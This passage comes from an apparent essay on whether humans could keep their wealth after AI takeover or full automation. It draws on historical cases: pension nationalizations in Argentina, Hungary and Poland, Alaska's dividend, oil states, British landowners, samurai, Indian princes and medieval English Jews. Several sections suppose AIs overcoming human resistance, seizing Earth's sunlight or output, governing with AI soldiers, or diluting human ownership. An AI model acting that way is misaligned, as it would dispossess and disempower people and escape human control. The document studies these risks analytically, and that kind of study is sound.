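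Critics of the comparison have pointed out that Arnault gives large sums to charity. They think an AI might care about humans a little, and that this would be enough for it to spare them. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, estimates that keeping humans physically alive would probably delay the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The delay would reduce the resources they could eventually use by well under a billionth. Redwood Research agrees with Yudkowsky that if AIs had full power and no motive to spare humans, their industry would eventually kill everyone. Yudkowsky applies his comparison only to AIs that don't care about humans. How likely AIs are to care slightly remains in dispute, and neither the contest model nor Arnault's fortune can settle that.

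Slight concern also doesn't always lead to a small gift. Let *a* be what an AI spends on its own projects, *h* what it spends on humans, and *ε* the weight it gives to humans. If it maximizes

*(1 − ε) ln a + ε ln h*

it spends exactly the fraction *ε* of its income on humans, however small *ε* is. If it maximizes (1 − *ε*)*a* + *εh* instead, and *ε* is less than a half, it spends nothing on them, because another dollar for its own projects is always worth more. So it matters whether the AI's own projects become less valuable to it as it gets richer. An AI could also care about humans in a way that they wouldn't like, for instance by wanting to preserve a few of them in an enclosure.

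Another reply is that humans would be keeping what they already own, not asking for a gift. Arnault may never send a stranger $77, but he doesn't steal that amount from strangers, because robbery brings trouble with the police and might alarm the people he does business with. An AI that wanted to seize Earth's sunlight might likewise have to overcome human resistance, worry other AIs or damage a property system it relied on. Because the gain is such a tiny part of its income, even a small cost could make the seizure unprofitable. This is the fixed cost from Grossman's model, and it protects humans only if the AI can't avoid it. Yudkowsky expects superintelligent AIs to be so far ahead of humans that they could overcome resistance with almost no effort.

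These replies work much better for sunlight than for 1% of world output, because 1% is about 22 million times the fraction of the Sun's output that reaches Earth. For Arnault, 1% would be $1.7 billion. People who would never steal $77 might go to considerable trouble for $1.7 billion, and an AI would need to care about humans much more to give up 1% of its income than to leave a hole in its shell for Earth's sunlight. A billionth of the Sun's output would give humans about twice the light that now falls on Earth, but that share is only one ten-millionth of 1%.

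## Retirees, pension savers and Alaska's oil dividend

Millions of people already live on savings, pensions and public payments that they could not defend by force against younger people, but few of them have to. Governments that have taken or reduced these incomes have usually done so by passing a law or a budget.

### The wealth of older Americans

The Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview* describes quarterly estimates since 1989 of how American household wealth is divided by age, income and other characteristics. *The great Boomer hoard* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that households aged 55 and over held nearly $140 trillion in the second quarter of 2026, about three quarters of all household wealth. People of that age make up about 31% of the population.

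Many people in their late fifties still work, so Americans over 70 are a better example of retirees. They own 31% of household wealth, up from 19% in 1989, according to Federal Reserve data that Fortune (2025) cites. Bloomberg's *Baby Boomers Over 70 Hold More Than 30% of Wealth* (2023) reported that in late 2023 they were 11% of the population and held 30% of household wealth and close to 38% of company shares and mutual funds. On average, they had about three and a half times as much wealth per person as younger Americans, including children.

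Population ageing explains only part of the increase. The average household headed by someone 75 or older had 1.05 times the national average wealth in 1983 and 1.5 times in 2022, according to NBER's *Shifting Wealth of US Age Groups*. Bloomberg attributes much of the recent gain to rising house and share prices.

This is encouraging for people who hope to live on property, but American retirees have an advantage that humans would lose under full automation. Every year new people retire with savings from decades of work. If wages disappeared, no new savers would replace what older owners spent.

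The averages also hide large differences among older Americans. The median household headed by someone 75 or older had $504,000 in 2025, according to CBS News' *These 18 million households now rank as the richest in the U.S*, but nearly 10% of Americans over 65 were poor. The richest tenth of baby boomer households held 71% of their generation's wealth in 2022, Lichtenberg reports, while nearly a third of Americans aged 55 and over had no retirement savings.

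### Why younger people leave it alone

Younger Americans would increase their wealth by about 45% on average if they seized everything that people over 70 own and divided it up, but no major party proposes this.

One reason older people's property is safe is that they vote at higher rates than the young. In the 2024 election, about three quarters of citizens over 65 voted, compared with about half of those under 25. People in their fifties and early sixties, who expect to draw pensions soon, have much the same interest. But people over 65 are a minority of voters, so votes alone can't explain this safety.

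Family ties also give younger people reasons not to take retirees' savings. Many care about their parents, would have to support them if the state took their parents' savings, and expect to inherit from them. A man of 45 whose mother owns a house has little to gain from a law that confiscates it and gives him an average share of everyone's houses.

Nearly everyone expects to grow old, and Hanson hoped this expectation would restrain ems. Retirees also hold most of their property under the same law as everyone else. A company pays the same dividend on a share whether its owner is 30 or 80. Unless it singled out owners by age, a law that took retirees' shares would also hurt founders, banks and young savers.

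Public pensions have much less legal protection. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the US Supreme Court ruled that workers have no property right in their future Social Security benefits. Ephram Nestor, a Bulgarian immigrant, had paid contributions for 19 years. The government deported him for having once belonged to the Communist Party. It then stopped his pension under a law that applied to people deported on such grounds, so other pensioners had no reason to fear losing theirs.

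AIs would have no human parents, would not stand to inherit anything from humans, and might come to outvote humans. Humans would then have to rely mainly on property law that they share with the AIs, as Hanson advised.

### Argentina's pension funds

A government can single out compulsory pension accounts more easily than ordinary shares, because a special law creates them and another can abolish them. From 1994, Argentine workers could choose between a state pension, which used current contributions to pay current pensioners, and a personal account with a private fund. By October 2008 the private funds had 9.5 million members, about a quarter of the population, according to PBS's *The Empty ATM* (2008).

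That month President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner announced that the state would take over the funds. The head of the funds' association learned of the plan from the newspapers. PBS reported the funds' value as $30 billion, but the amount eventually transferred was $25.5 billion, according to Bertranou, Cetrángolo and colleagues (2018), in *Pension Privatization and Reversal of Pension Reforms in Argentina*. The lower house approved the plan on 7 November, and the Senate passed it about two weeks later by 46 votes to 18, as MercoPress' *Government hails nationalization of pension funds* (2008) reported.

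Mesa-Lago explains in *La ley de reforma de la previsión social argentina* that the new law abolished the private accounts and moved their members into a single public system. Members received a right to a public pension in place of their savings. It would pay a flat basic pension plus, for each year of contributions, 1.5% of their average wage over their last ten years of work. Someone who had contributed for 35 years could expect about 74.5% of their wage in total. The government promised that nobody would be worse off, but Bertranou and colleagues note that this was nearly impossible to check, because the private accounts had never guaranteed a particular pension.

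Most Argentines welcomed the change. In a late 2008 survey, 89.5% of respondents supported government control of pensions, and the two main trade union federations backed the law. The private funds charged high fees and had just lost a lot of money in the financial crisis. Many of their members would have needed a state top-up to reach even the minimum pension. Savers could vote, but many preferred a pension promised by the state to keeping their private accounts.

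The government also gained from the transfer, which Bertranou and colleagues credit with eliminating the public pension system's deficit and helping to reduce government debt from 53% of output to 38% between 2009 and 2011. The private funds had put much of their money into government bonds, so some of what the state took over was its own debt.

In 2013 Argentina's Supreme Court upheld the takeover, according to *Propiedad y seguridad social en un fallo de la Corte Suprema argentina* (2015). Pensamiento Civil (2015) cites the Rossi case, in which the court ruled that members could not recover their compulsory contributions.

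Savers with voluntary contributions did better. Notife's *AFJP* reports that about 375,000 members had such contributions in their accounts, made by themselves or their employers. The law had promised them a choice of who would manage this money, but after six years the government still hadn't issued the necessary rules. The court called the delay unreasonable, struck down that part of the law and ordered the government to return the money. It left lower courts to decide how to adjust the sums for inflation. Some courts had used a bank deposit rate well below inflation, so even savers who won could lose much of what their money had earned in the state fund, which had returned 341%.

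A public pension can also lose value without any change in who owns it. After the peso collapsed in 2002, the Argentine government raised the minimum pension repeatedly but mostly left higher pensions alone. By mid-2008 the minimum had risen by 360% and the highest pensions by 63% to 79%, so the highest pensions had fallen by more than 60% relative to the minimum. Pensioners had more than 400,000 lawsuits pending in 2011. Applying the Supreme Court's rulings on how to calculate pensions would have cost about 2% of national output a year.

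The takeover did not change the human share. If a state did the same in an economy where AIs owned most of the capital, humans would receive transfers instead of property income.

### Hungary and Poland

Hungary put more pressure on individual savers. In late 2010 its parliament gave about three million members of compulsory private pension funds until the end of January 2011 to decide whether to stay. Those who stayed would earn no further state pension, although their employers would still have to pay into the state system. About 97% moved to the state system, along with about 3 trillion forints, or a tenth of a year's national output. They received state pension rights for the years they had paid into a private fund, and could withdraw any investment returns above inflation. The government used the rest to reduce its debt and cover other spending.

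Savers got little help from the courts. Parliament had already limited the Hungarian Constitutional Court's power to review laws on taxes and the budget. The European Court of Human Rights declared a complaint about the pension changes inadmissible in *E.B. v. Hungary* (2013).

In February 2014 Poland took 51.5% of the assets in every private pension account without asking savers. The assets were worth about 153 billion zlotys, or $50 billion, and most were government bonds, which the state cancelled. In return, savers received credits of equal value in the public pension system, and these credits grow in line with the country's output. Savers also had to choose whether to keep sending part of their future contributions to a private fund, and about 2.5 million chose to continue. In November 2015 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal upheld the transfer on the grounds that the compulsory contributions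 were public money, not the savers' private property.

These changes were not unusual. By 2018, eighteen of the thirty countries that had privatized their pensions had fully or partly reversed the change, according to Social Protection and Human Rights. On a rough count, the thirty systems had lasted an average of 12 years, counting each one until its reversal or until 2018 if it was still in place. This means that a system that had not yet been reversed had about a 5% chance of reversal each year, known as its hazard rate. At that rate, only about one system in five would last 30 years.

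That figure overstates the danger to existing savings. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania reduced or suspended new contributions in 2009 but left the money already in accounts. Argentina, Hungary and Poland all gave savers something in return. Still, a compulsory account in someone's name was much less secure than its owner might have thought, even in countries where the owners could vote.

### Alaska's dividend

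The Alaska Permanent Fund belongs to the state, not to individual Alaskans. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of Alaska's royalties from oil and other minerals into a fund whose principal the government could invest but not spend. According to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Releases the 2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026), the fund was worth $86.3 billion and had paid out $51.4 billion for dividends and state services since 1977.

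Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. Children qualify, and nobody has to work to receive it. Applicants must have lived in Alaska for the whole previous calendar year and intend to stay. Long absences and some criminal convictions can disqualify them. In September 2026, the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026) announced a process for people with overturned convictions to claim the dividends they had missed.

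For more than three decades, Alaska calculated the dividend using a formula in state law, based on the fund's income over five years. Then oil prices fell, and the state had few other sources of revenue because it has no personal income tax or statewide sales tax. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend, and each Alaskan received $1,022 instead of about $2,050.

State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, but the Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them in *Wielechowski v. State* in 2017. The judges held that the legislature must approve money for the dividend every year, as it does for other spending, and that the governor can veto it. The constitution protects the fund's principal, but it doesn't give residents a right to a dividend.

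| Year | Payment per person | Energy payment included |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2,072 | none |
| 2016 | $1,022 | none |
| 2017 | $1,100 | none |
| 2018 | $1,600 | none |
| 2019 | $1,606 | none |
| 2020 | $992 | none |
| 2021 | $1,114 | none |
| 2022 | $3,284 | about $650 |
| 2023 | $1,312 | none |
| 2024 | $1,702 | $298 |
| 2025 | $1,000 | none |
| 2026 | $1,200 | $200 |

The 2025 dividend was the lowest ever after inflation (Sabbatini, *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1*), and the regular part of the 2026 payment was again only $1,000. Votes do seem to help recipients, because since 2020 lawmakers have approved larger dividends in election years than in other years (Juneau Empire, *Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000*, 2025).

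The 2025 dividend was expected to cost $685 million, about 0.8% of the fund's value. The fund also pays for 50–60% of the state's operations, so the dividend competes with schools and health care for money. If the state had instead divided the fund equally among the roughly 685,000 recipients, each would own about $126,000 and earn $6,300 a year at a 5% return, but the state would then have to tax people or cut services. The fund has lasted 50 years, whereas many Alaskans might have sold their individual shares, as many Russians sold the vouchers they received when their government privatized state companies in the early 1990s.

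Alaskans lost half their dividend even though most voters received it and the fund was doing well. The money stayed in Alaska and paid for services they used. A public fund could cut its payments to humans in the same way without anyone seizing its assets, but if AIs decided how to spend the money saved, humans might get nothing in return.

### Whether states neglect people they don't need

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that AI could remove much of the reason for states to look after their people. Since the Industrial Revolution, a government that wanted a strong economy and army has needed healthy, educated people to work, pay taxes and fight. Workers could also strike, and soldiers could refuse orders. If AI did the work and produced the revenue, a government would gain more by spending on data centres than on schools, and people would have little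 leverage over it. Drago and Laine compare this with the resource curse, in which some countries rich in oil or minerals end up with corrupt governments and poor citizens.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, makes a broader version of the argument. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human workers, officials and soldiers. As AI takes over those roles, each system could drift away from what people want, and changes in one would make the others harder to correct. For example, companies that no longer needed workers could lobby for laws that suited them, and a government that relied on taxes from those companies would have reason to agree.

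Retirees are an imperfect counterexample to the argument, which concerns a future in which the state doesn't need any of its people. Governments do spend huge sums on people who no longer work and often receive more from the state than they pay in taxes. But retirees live among workers who expect to retire too, and a government that abandoned them would anger people it still needs. Oil states are a closer match because they can fund themselves without taxing much human work.

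### What oil states do with their revenue

Equatorial Guinea fits the pessimistic argument well. Large oil discoveries in the 1990s made it one of the richest countries in Africa by output per person. Yet a 2006 household survey found more than three quarters of its people in poverty, and that year the president's son bought a $30 million mansion in Malibu. Foreign companies produced the oil with few local workers, and President Teodoro Obiang, who had taken power in a coup in 1979, didn't need to tax the rest of the population.

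Norway had been a democracy for generations before it found oil in 1969. Its government saves most of the oil revenue in a fund now worth around $2 trillion and spends about 3% of the fund's value each year on public services. Norway shows that a state can share great resource wealth with its people. We can't infer from it how a state would treat people it no longer needed, because most Norwegian adults work and their taxes still pay for much of the budget.

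The Gulf monarchies are a better test. Kuwait and Qatar don't tax their citizens' wages, and give them free health care and education, subsidized housing and well-paid government jobs. Foreigners do most of the work in private companies but receive few of these benefits. In Qatar, only about one resident in eight is a citizen. These states hardly need their citizens' work, yet they look after them much better than the foreigners who build their cities. A simple version of the argument predicts that they would favor the workers they need.

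Gulf rulers have other reasons to pay their citizens. Citizens have family and tribal ties to the ruling families, serve in the army and police, and could rebel. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, Kuwait's emir gave every citizen 1,000 dinars, about $3,500, and free basic food for more than a year. The Saudi king announced about $130 billion in spending on housing, wages and other benefits. Such payments can buy loyalty even from people who produce very little.

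But a ruler who shares wealth only with citizens can decide who is a citizen. Since 2024, Kuwait's government has revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had acquired it by marriage. Their economic value to the state did not protect them, though they had done nothing to reduce it.

Cash payments can also lose nearly all their value through inflation. In 2010 Iran cut fuel and bread subsidies and began paying nearly everyone 455,000 rials a month, worth about $45 at the time. The government left the amount unchanged for more than a decade, and its value fell to less than $2 at the market exchange rate.

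Statistical studies disagree about how much oil itself makes countries less democratic. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found that becoming more dependent on resources did not generally make a country less democratic. Some oil states may have been dictatorships before they came to depend on oil.

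In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross offer a way to reconcile these results. They find that oil began to hold back democracy only around the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies and started collecting most of the profits. If the same applies to AI, a government that receives AI profits directly would be freer to ignore its people than one that has to tax thousands of human shareholders.

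These countries suggest that Drago and Laine are right about the importance of leverage but overstate how much it depends on work. People who don't work can keep an income if they can vote their rulers out or threaten to overthrow them. But even the richest oil monarchies have needed human soldiers and police, many with relatives among the citizens. A ruler with AI soldiers would not need them, and neither would AIs that governed for themselves.

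## Landowners, samurai and Indian princes

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* (2024) that humans who lived on their capital would decline as the landed aristocracy did in the Industrial Revolution. Landowners began that period with most of society's capital and firm control of politics, just when mills, canals and railways needed enormous investments. Within one or two centuries they had become at best a minor force, in many countries without any violence. Millidge thinks this would happen to human owners even if AIs obeyed the law and took nothing from them.

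One reason is that growth creates new kinds of property. Factories were riskier and less familiar than land, but they could earn much more and expand much faster, so industrialists who started with little overtook landowners. Buying a bit of everything would protect owners only if shares in young firms were for sale, and some of these firms hardly need outsiders' money. For example, an industrialist might borrow to buy one mill and pay for the next out of its profits.

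Landlords also couldn't charge industrialists the full value of the land they used. A landlord knew roughly what a field would yield, so he could set a rent that left the farmer almost nothing to save. A mill owner knew much better than his landlord what a site would earn, and could make landlords compete for his business. Millidge expects AI firms to keep part of the gains from human-owned capital for the same reason, and to reinvest them. He adds that managers know more about their company than its shareholders do, so humans might lose control of AI firms well before they lost ownership.

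Millidge concludes that if newcomers receive even a small part of new wealth, the original owners' share eventually falls almost to nothing. How soon depends heavily on how much newcomers receive. Suppose humans own everything at first. Each time the economy doubles, newcomers receive half of the new wealth, and existing owners divide the other half in proportion to what they have. The human share then falls by a quarter with every doubling and reaches 1% after 16 doublings. If newcomers received only 1% of the new wealth, reaching 1% would take more than 900 doublings. Millidge guesses that newcomers got more than half of the new wealth in the Industrial Revolution, but he gives no data.

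He doesn't expect dilution to make humans poor. He points out that a minor rich person with a country house now lives better in most ways than a powerful lord did a few centuries ago. A reader of the essay doubted that peaceful dilution would be bad, and compared humans who resist it to aristocrats trying to halt the Industrial Revolution.

British landowners, Japan's samurai and India's princes all kept property or a guaranteed income after they stopped governing. Only the British landowners lost much of their position in the way Millidge describes.

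### British landowners

Around 1700, Britain's farmland was worth four to five years of national income, when all national wealth was worth about seven. Farmland made up roughly half of national wealth in 1800, about a fifth by the 1880s and well under a tenth by 1914. In the 1870s some 7,500 families, from dukes to country squires, owned four fifths of the land in the British Isles, according to a New York Review of Books review of David Cannadine's *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* (1990). If landed families owned a similar fraction throughout, their farmland fell from about 40% of national wealth in 1800 to 16% in the 1880s and around 5% in 1914.

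British landowners stayed at the top of the wealth rankings for longer. Until about 1880, more than half of the richest people in Britain were landowners, and the richest of them were wealthier than any businessman until about 1914. Scott (2021), in *The anatomy of Britain's inter-war super-rich*, reconstructed a tax office list of everyone with an income above £50,000 in 1928–29, an income that corresponded to a fortune of about £1 million. Landowners made up 9.4% of the millionaires in his data. The Dukes of Bedford and Westminster, the richest aristocrats, came seventh and eighth with £360,000 and £336,000 a year. The shipping magnate John Ellerman, whose father had left £600, had an income of more than £1.5 million a year.

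Growth elsewhere in the economy explains the first part of this decline. Farmland prices rose during the first three quarters of the nineteenth century, so landowners got richer while farmland's share of national wealth fell by more than half. This is the dilution Millidge has in mind, and at this stage it did not require anyone to take wealth from landowners.

In the late 1870s railways reached the North American prairies, and cheap wheat arrived in Britain during a run of bad harvests. English farmland lost almost two thirds of its value by the early 1900s. Cannadine dates the aristocracy's decline from this collapse. His evidence is mostly individual cases, and the historian Lawrence Stone complained in the London Review of Books that his book has thousands of figures but almost no statistics.

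Bond and Morton, in *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, collected the official valuations of what 3,074 hereditary peers left when they died, and found no link between these and farmland prices. Peers' fortunes kept growing through the farm depression, which suggests that many had already moved money into shares and other investments. But the valuations leave out land held under family settlements, which let each heir use an estate without owning it outright. Most of the great estates were settled, so the data omit much of the property that lost value. The data show that peers had other wealth to fall back on, but it is less clear whether the depression cost them little overall.

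Landowners who tried to switch later did so at a bad time. According to Scott, most of the big land sales came in 1919–21 or afterwards, when prices had already fallen far. The richest families had usually begun to diversify in the nineteenth century, and most of those who dropped out were gentry and minor aristocrats.

By then landowners had also lost control of Parliament. In 1880, 394 of the 652 members of the House of Commons came from the nobility or gentry, and between the world wars barely a tenth did. In 1909 the House of Lords, where the peers sat, rejected a budget that taxed land and high incomes, and two years later it lost the power to block budgets. Parliament introduced the modern inheritance tax in 1894 with a top rate of 8%. The top rate rose to 40% after the First World War and 80% after the Second. A 40% tax once every thirty years takes as much from an estate as a yearly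 wealth tax of 1.7%, and an 80% tax takes as much as a yearly tax of 5.2%.

Peers who inherited their titles from 1920 onwards left nearly £10 million less on average, in 2018 prices, than the earlier trend implied. Businessmen's heirs paid the same death duties, so this wasn't expropriation aimed at landowners. The richest 1% of Britons owned about 70% of the country's wealth around 1900 and less than 20% in the early 1980s. Bond and Morton find that peers lost ground along with the rest of the rich, though perhaps somewhat faster.

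Irish landlords fared worse. Most were Protestants with close ties to Britain, while their tenants were mainly Catholic, so opponents could easily single them out. From 1903 the British government lent tenants the money to buy their farms and paid landlords a bonus for selling. Between 1920 and 1923, during the war of independence and the civil war, arsonists burned more than 250 country houses.

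### What the British aristocracy still owns

British peers are still rich. The Conversation's *The British aristocracy* puts their average wealth at death, in today's money, at more than £20 million in the early twentieth century, about £5 million after the Second World War and nearly £15 million in the decade after 2008. Output per person has grown roughly fivefold since the early 1900s, so their wealth relative to average incomes has fallen to about a seventh of what it was, a loss of about 1.9% a year. At this rate, owners' relative wealth would take about 240 years to fall to 1% of its original level.

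The true decline may have been slower, because these figures leave out trusts. Cummins estimates in *Hidden Wealth* that English elites conceal around 20% of their inheritances. Counting this money removes at least 40% of the recorded fall in the wealth share of the richest tenth over the past century.

However, the average for peers includes businessmen who received titles. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022) finds that these newcomers were much richer than the older landed peers, and that their wealth masked the older peers' decline between the wars. In that study, the overall average did not fall seriously until the Second World War.

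Aristocrats and gentry still own at least 30% of England, according to Guardian reporting quoted in ArtsJournal's *Dirty Little Secret*. The true figure is probably higher, because 17% of the land isn't in the land register and much of that has probably never been sold. About 25,000 owners hold half of England, according to Brett Christophers in the New Statesman. But farmland now makes up no more than about 2% of national wealth, so 30% of it is worth well under 1% of the total. Land in prime locations did far better. The Duke of Westminster's family owns much of Mayfair and Belgravia in central London, and the 2025 Sunday Times Rich List valued its fortune at nearly £10 billion.

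In 1990, Stone thought most of the surviving landed families would last well into the twenty-first century. Farming had become profitable again, lawyers had found ways around inheritance taxes, and a family could pay its taxes for a generation by selling one Titian. About twenty great houses also attracted crowds of paying visitors.

### The samurai

The samurai were hereditary warriors who governed Japan until 1868. With their families they made up about 5% of the population, and most lived on stipends that their lords paid in rice. In 1868 low-ranking samurai from a few strong domains overthrew the shogun, the country's military ruler, in the emperor's name. Three years later their government abolished the lords' domains and took over paying the stipends.

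Basco and Tang report in *The Samurai Bond* that samurai stipends took up between a quarter and a third of Japanese government spending in the 1870s. The state received less and less in return, especially after it began to conscript commoners into the army in 1873. In December of that year, it offered a lump sum to samurai with small stipends who chose to give them up. Half was in cash and half in government bonds, according to the National Archives of Japan's *Sample of Government Certificate for the Stipend (25Yen)*. The government extended the offer to all samurai in 1874, and about a third of those eligible accepted.

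In 1876 the government made the exchange compulsory and paid only in bonds. *Samurai disestablished* reports that holders of stipends of 1,000 yen a year or more received bonds worth 5 to 7.5 years of income, at 5% interest. Holders of smaller stipends received up to 14 years of income, at up to 7%. So a lord who received five years' income in bonds kept a quarter of his old income as interest (5 × 5%), while a poor samurai on the best of these terms kept 98% (14 × 7%).

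Even 98% of a small stipend wasn't enough to live on. About 262,000 samurai received 7% bonds worth 415 yen on average, which paid 29 yen a year, less than a Tokyo labourer could earn. At the other extreme, 519 people received bonds averaging more than 60,000 yen. Across all the exchanges, the government issued 210 million yen in cash and bonds, nearly half a year's national income. The yearly cost to the government fell from 34.6 million yen before 1868 to 12.8 million after 1876.

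The bonds paid fixed sums of money, whereas the old stipends had kept pace with the price of rice. *Financial Stabilization in Meiji Japan* describes sharp inflation from 1878 to 1881, followed by an equally intense deflation. The price of rice roughly doubled between 1877 and 1880. If a lord's interest replaced a quarter of his income in 1876, by 1880 it bought only about an eighth as much rice as his old stipend had. Samurai who kept their bonds until the mid-1880s regained most of this purchasing power, but those who had sold at a discount during the inflation regained none. The government redeemed the last bonds by 1906.

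Some samurai rebelled. Samurai Archives' *Meiji period* lists the loss of stipends, government posts and status among the grievances behind several revolts in the 1870s. The largest began in early 1877 under Saigō Takamori, a leader of the 1868 revolution who had quit the government when it refused to attack Korea. Around 30,000 men followed him, and the new conscript army defeated them within eight months. The government spent about 42 million yen on the war. It printed much of this money, which added to the inflation that reduced the value of all samurai bonds. It borrowed another 15 million from a bank that former lords had founded with their own bonds, so the richest people hurt by the exchange helped fund the war against the rebels.

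*Making reform and stability compatible with each other* (Yamada, 2021) explains why the lords and the poorer samurai didn't unite. The government found places in the civil service, schools, banks and commerce for those with money or education, and kept them out of the army. These were the people most able to lead a rebellion, and without them the rest were too weak. New rules also let banks use the bonds as capital. The number of national banks rose from 6 to 153 in three years, and by 1879 samurai and nobles had provided 76% of their capital. But only 27% of the bonds by value went into these banks, and ordinary samurai had little to invest.

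Many former lords stayed rich for another two generations. After the Second World War a one-off tax took up to 90% of the largest Japanese fortunes, and the constitution of 1947 abolished the nobility.

### The Indian princes

When British rule in India ended in 1947, more than 500 princes governed about two fifths of the subcontinent. Over the next two years, nearly all the princes within the new India handed over their states. In return they kept their titles and private property and received a tax-free yearly payment called a privy purse. A common formula gave a prince 15% of the first 100,000 rupees of his state's annual revenue, 10% of the next 400,000 and 7.5% of the rest, up to a maximum of one million rupees. If his state collected a million rupees a year, he received 92,500. A few rulers of large states negotiated more, and the smallest purse was 192 rupees a year.

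The 1950 constitution guaranteed these payments. They fell from about 58 million rupees a year at first to 48 million, or $6.4 million, by 1970, because the government reduced some of the largest purses when their first holders died. Prices had also roughly doubled and the economy had grown, so the purses had shrunk from about 0.06% of India's output to 0.01% before they were abolished.

In 1970 the privy purses paid to India's former princes cost each Indian less than a tenth of a rupee a year. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi nevertheless made abolishing them a central part of her programme. Her party had split the year before, she needed the left's support, and several princes had become prominent opponents. The most famous was Gayatri Devi of Jaipur, who had won a seat in parliament by a huge margin in 1962.

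Gandhi first tried to amend the constitution. The lower house agreed, but in September 1970 the upper house voted 149 to 75 in favor, one vote short of the two thirds required. The president then signed orders withdrawing recognition from every prince, which would have ended the payments without an amendment. One of the princes, Madhavrao Scindia of Gwalior, challenged the orders, and the Supreme Court struck them down that December.

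Gandhi called an early election and won more than two thirds of the seats in the lower house. In December 1971 parliament passed an amendment that abolished the purses and cancelled all obligations to pay them, without compensation. This ended the guarantee after less than 22 years. The court upheld the amendment in 1993.

This is a clear example of the commitment problem. The princes could bargain in 1947 because they could delay joining India or refuse. Once they had handed over their states and armies, they had to rely on a constitution that others could change. The small size of the purses didn't protect them either. Abolishing the purses saved the government only about 0.1% of its spending, but the government valued the popular victory over an unpopular group much more than the money.

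The princes kept palaces, jewels and investments, although land reform and wealth taxes reduced these holdings. Some families turned palaces into hotels. Scindia later became a government minister for Gandhi's party, and so did his son.

### Slow decline and abolition by decree

| Group | Main kind of loss | How long it took | What was left |
|---|---|---|---|
| British landowners | Dilution, then taxes on all large fortunes | About 150 years | At least 30% of England's land; peers' wealth about a seventh of its level around 1900, relative to average incomes |
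| Samurai | Expropriation with partial compensation | Eight years from the revolution to compulsory bonds | From 25% to 98% of the old income in the typical cases, before inflation |
| Indian princes | Dilution of the purse, then expropriation without compensation | Under 22 years | None of the purse, but much private property |

The Japanese and Indian cases are weak evidence about Millidge's argument, because governments ended those incomes by decree while their owners were still adapting. But they do show how quickly a fixed claim on the state can disappear. A decree can leave owners no time to move their money into something else, whereas dilution takes decades. The Indian government took only 15 months to end the princes' incomes, even though it lost in parliament and in court and went through an election in that time.

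British history supports Millidge on an important point, because landowners had law, money and political power on their side in 1800 and their land still lost most of its share of national wealth. He also expects human political power to outlast human economic power. British landowners' political power did outlast their economic power, and landed families still supplied most of the House of Commons in 1880.

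But he overstates how completely they failed. More than a century into the Industrial Revolution, the greatest landowners were still richer than any industrialist, and peers as a group kept pace with other rich people. Their personal wealth fell most sharply after they had lost political control, during a period of world wars and very high taxes. Millidge's explanation assumes that property stays secure and attributes the decline to growth, so it leaves out much of this history.

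The slow British decline may also lead us to underestimate how quickly owners could lose their share. Peers' wealth is somewhat lower in real terms than it was in the early 1900s, so they fell behind by slightly more than the growth rate of output per person, which averaged less than 2% a year. In an economy that grew by 30% a year, owners whose wealth did not grow would fall to 1% of their original share in under 18 years.

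Humans would have one advantage over the landowners, who owned fields while others built the mills. Humans already own the AI companies, and if they kept their stakes and could buy into new firms, they would share in the growth from the beginning. Millidge's point about young firms that don't need outside money is the strongest reason to doubt that this would be enough.

Aristocrats could also join the people who were overtaking them. By 1920 more than forty peers were company directors, though promoters hired most of them for their names. Eight leading families married into the Barings, a banking dynasty, and about a tenth of the women aristocrats married between 1870 and 1914 were American, a few of them very rich. The children of these marriages belonged to both the old elite and the new one. Humans couldn't marry into a population of AIs. Millidge hopes people will eventually upload their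 minds and merge with AI systems, which is the nearest equivalent, but their wealth would then no longer count as part of the human share.

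## Commercial minorities with wealth and no army

Landowners, samurai and princes had governed before they lost their incomes. Most minorities that grew rich through trade or lending never held power. They were few, their neighbours knew who they were, and they had no soldiers. Human owners might be in a similar position if AIs ran both the economy and the state. Some of these minorities lived safely for centuries, while others lost nearly everything within months.

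### England's Jews under royal protection

In the mid-thirteenth century, England had perhaps 3,000 to 5,000 Jews among about 4 million people. The Church forbade Christians to lend at interest, and other trades were closing to Jews across Europe, so by 1200 English Jews did almost all of the country's lending against written bonds. As Koyama (2010) explains in *The political economy of expulsion*, the ban kept competitors out and interest rates high. Aaron of Lincoln, the most successful lender, was the richest man in England after the king and left about £100,000 when he died in 1186.

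At first the Crown took the estates of rich moneylenders when they died. Then in 1190 a mob in York massacred the city's Jews, apparently to burn the records of what people owed them. Richard I was furious about the lost revenue, according to chroniclers, and four years later his government set up a register of loans. Lenders had to put every loan in writing and leave a copy in a locked chest. Two Christians and two Jews kept the keys. If a borrower didn't pay, royal officials could seize his land and goods. An office called the Exchequer of the Jewry ran the system.

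The register made it harder to cancel a debt by attacking the lender. The king could also use it to see how much each lender owned, and he could tax Jews whenever he liked. In the 1230s these special taxes, called tallages, usually came to £3,000, and Henry III allowed several years to pay. Koyama argues that the Exchequer partly solved a commitment problem. The king couldn't bind himself to leave the lenders' wealth alone, but the income he expected from them gave him a reason to.

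That reason weakened when he needed money quickly. Suppose a lender's business earns $20 a year in his hands but only $5 in anyone else's, because nobody else knows the borrowers. The ruler takes half of the lender's income, or $10 a year. If the ruler discounts the future at 10% a year, these taxes are worth $100 to him, while he could sell the seized business for only $50, so he does better to leave the lender alone. But during a war he might discount the future at 25%. The taxes are then worth only $40 to him, less than the sale price, and he seizes the business.

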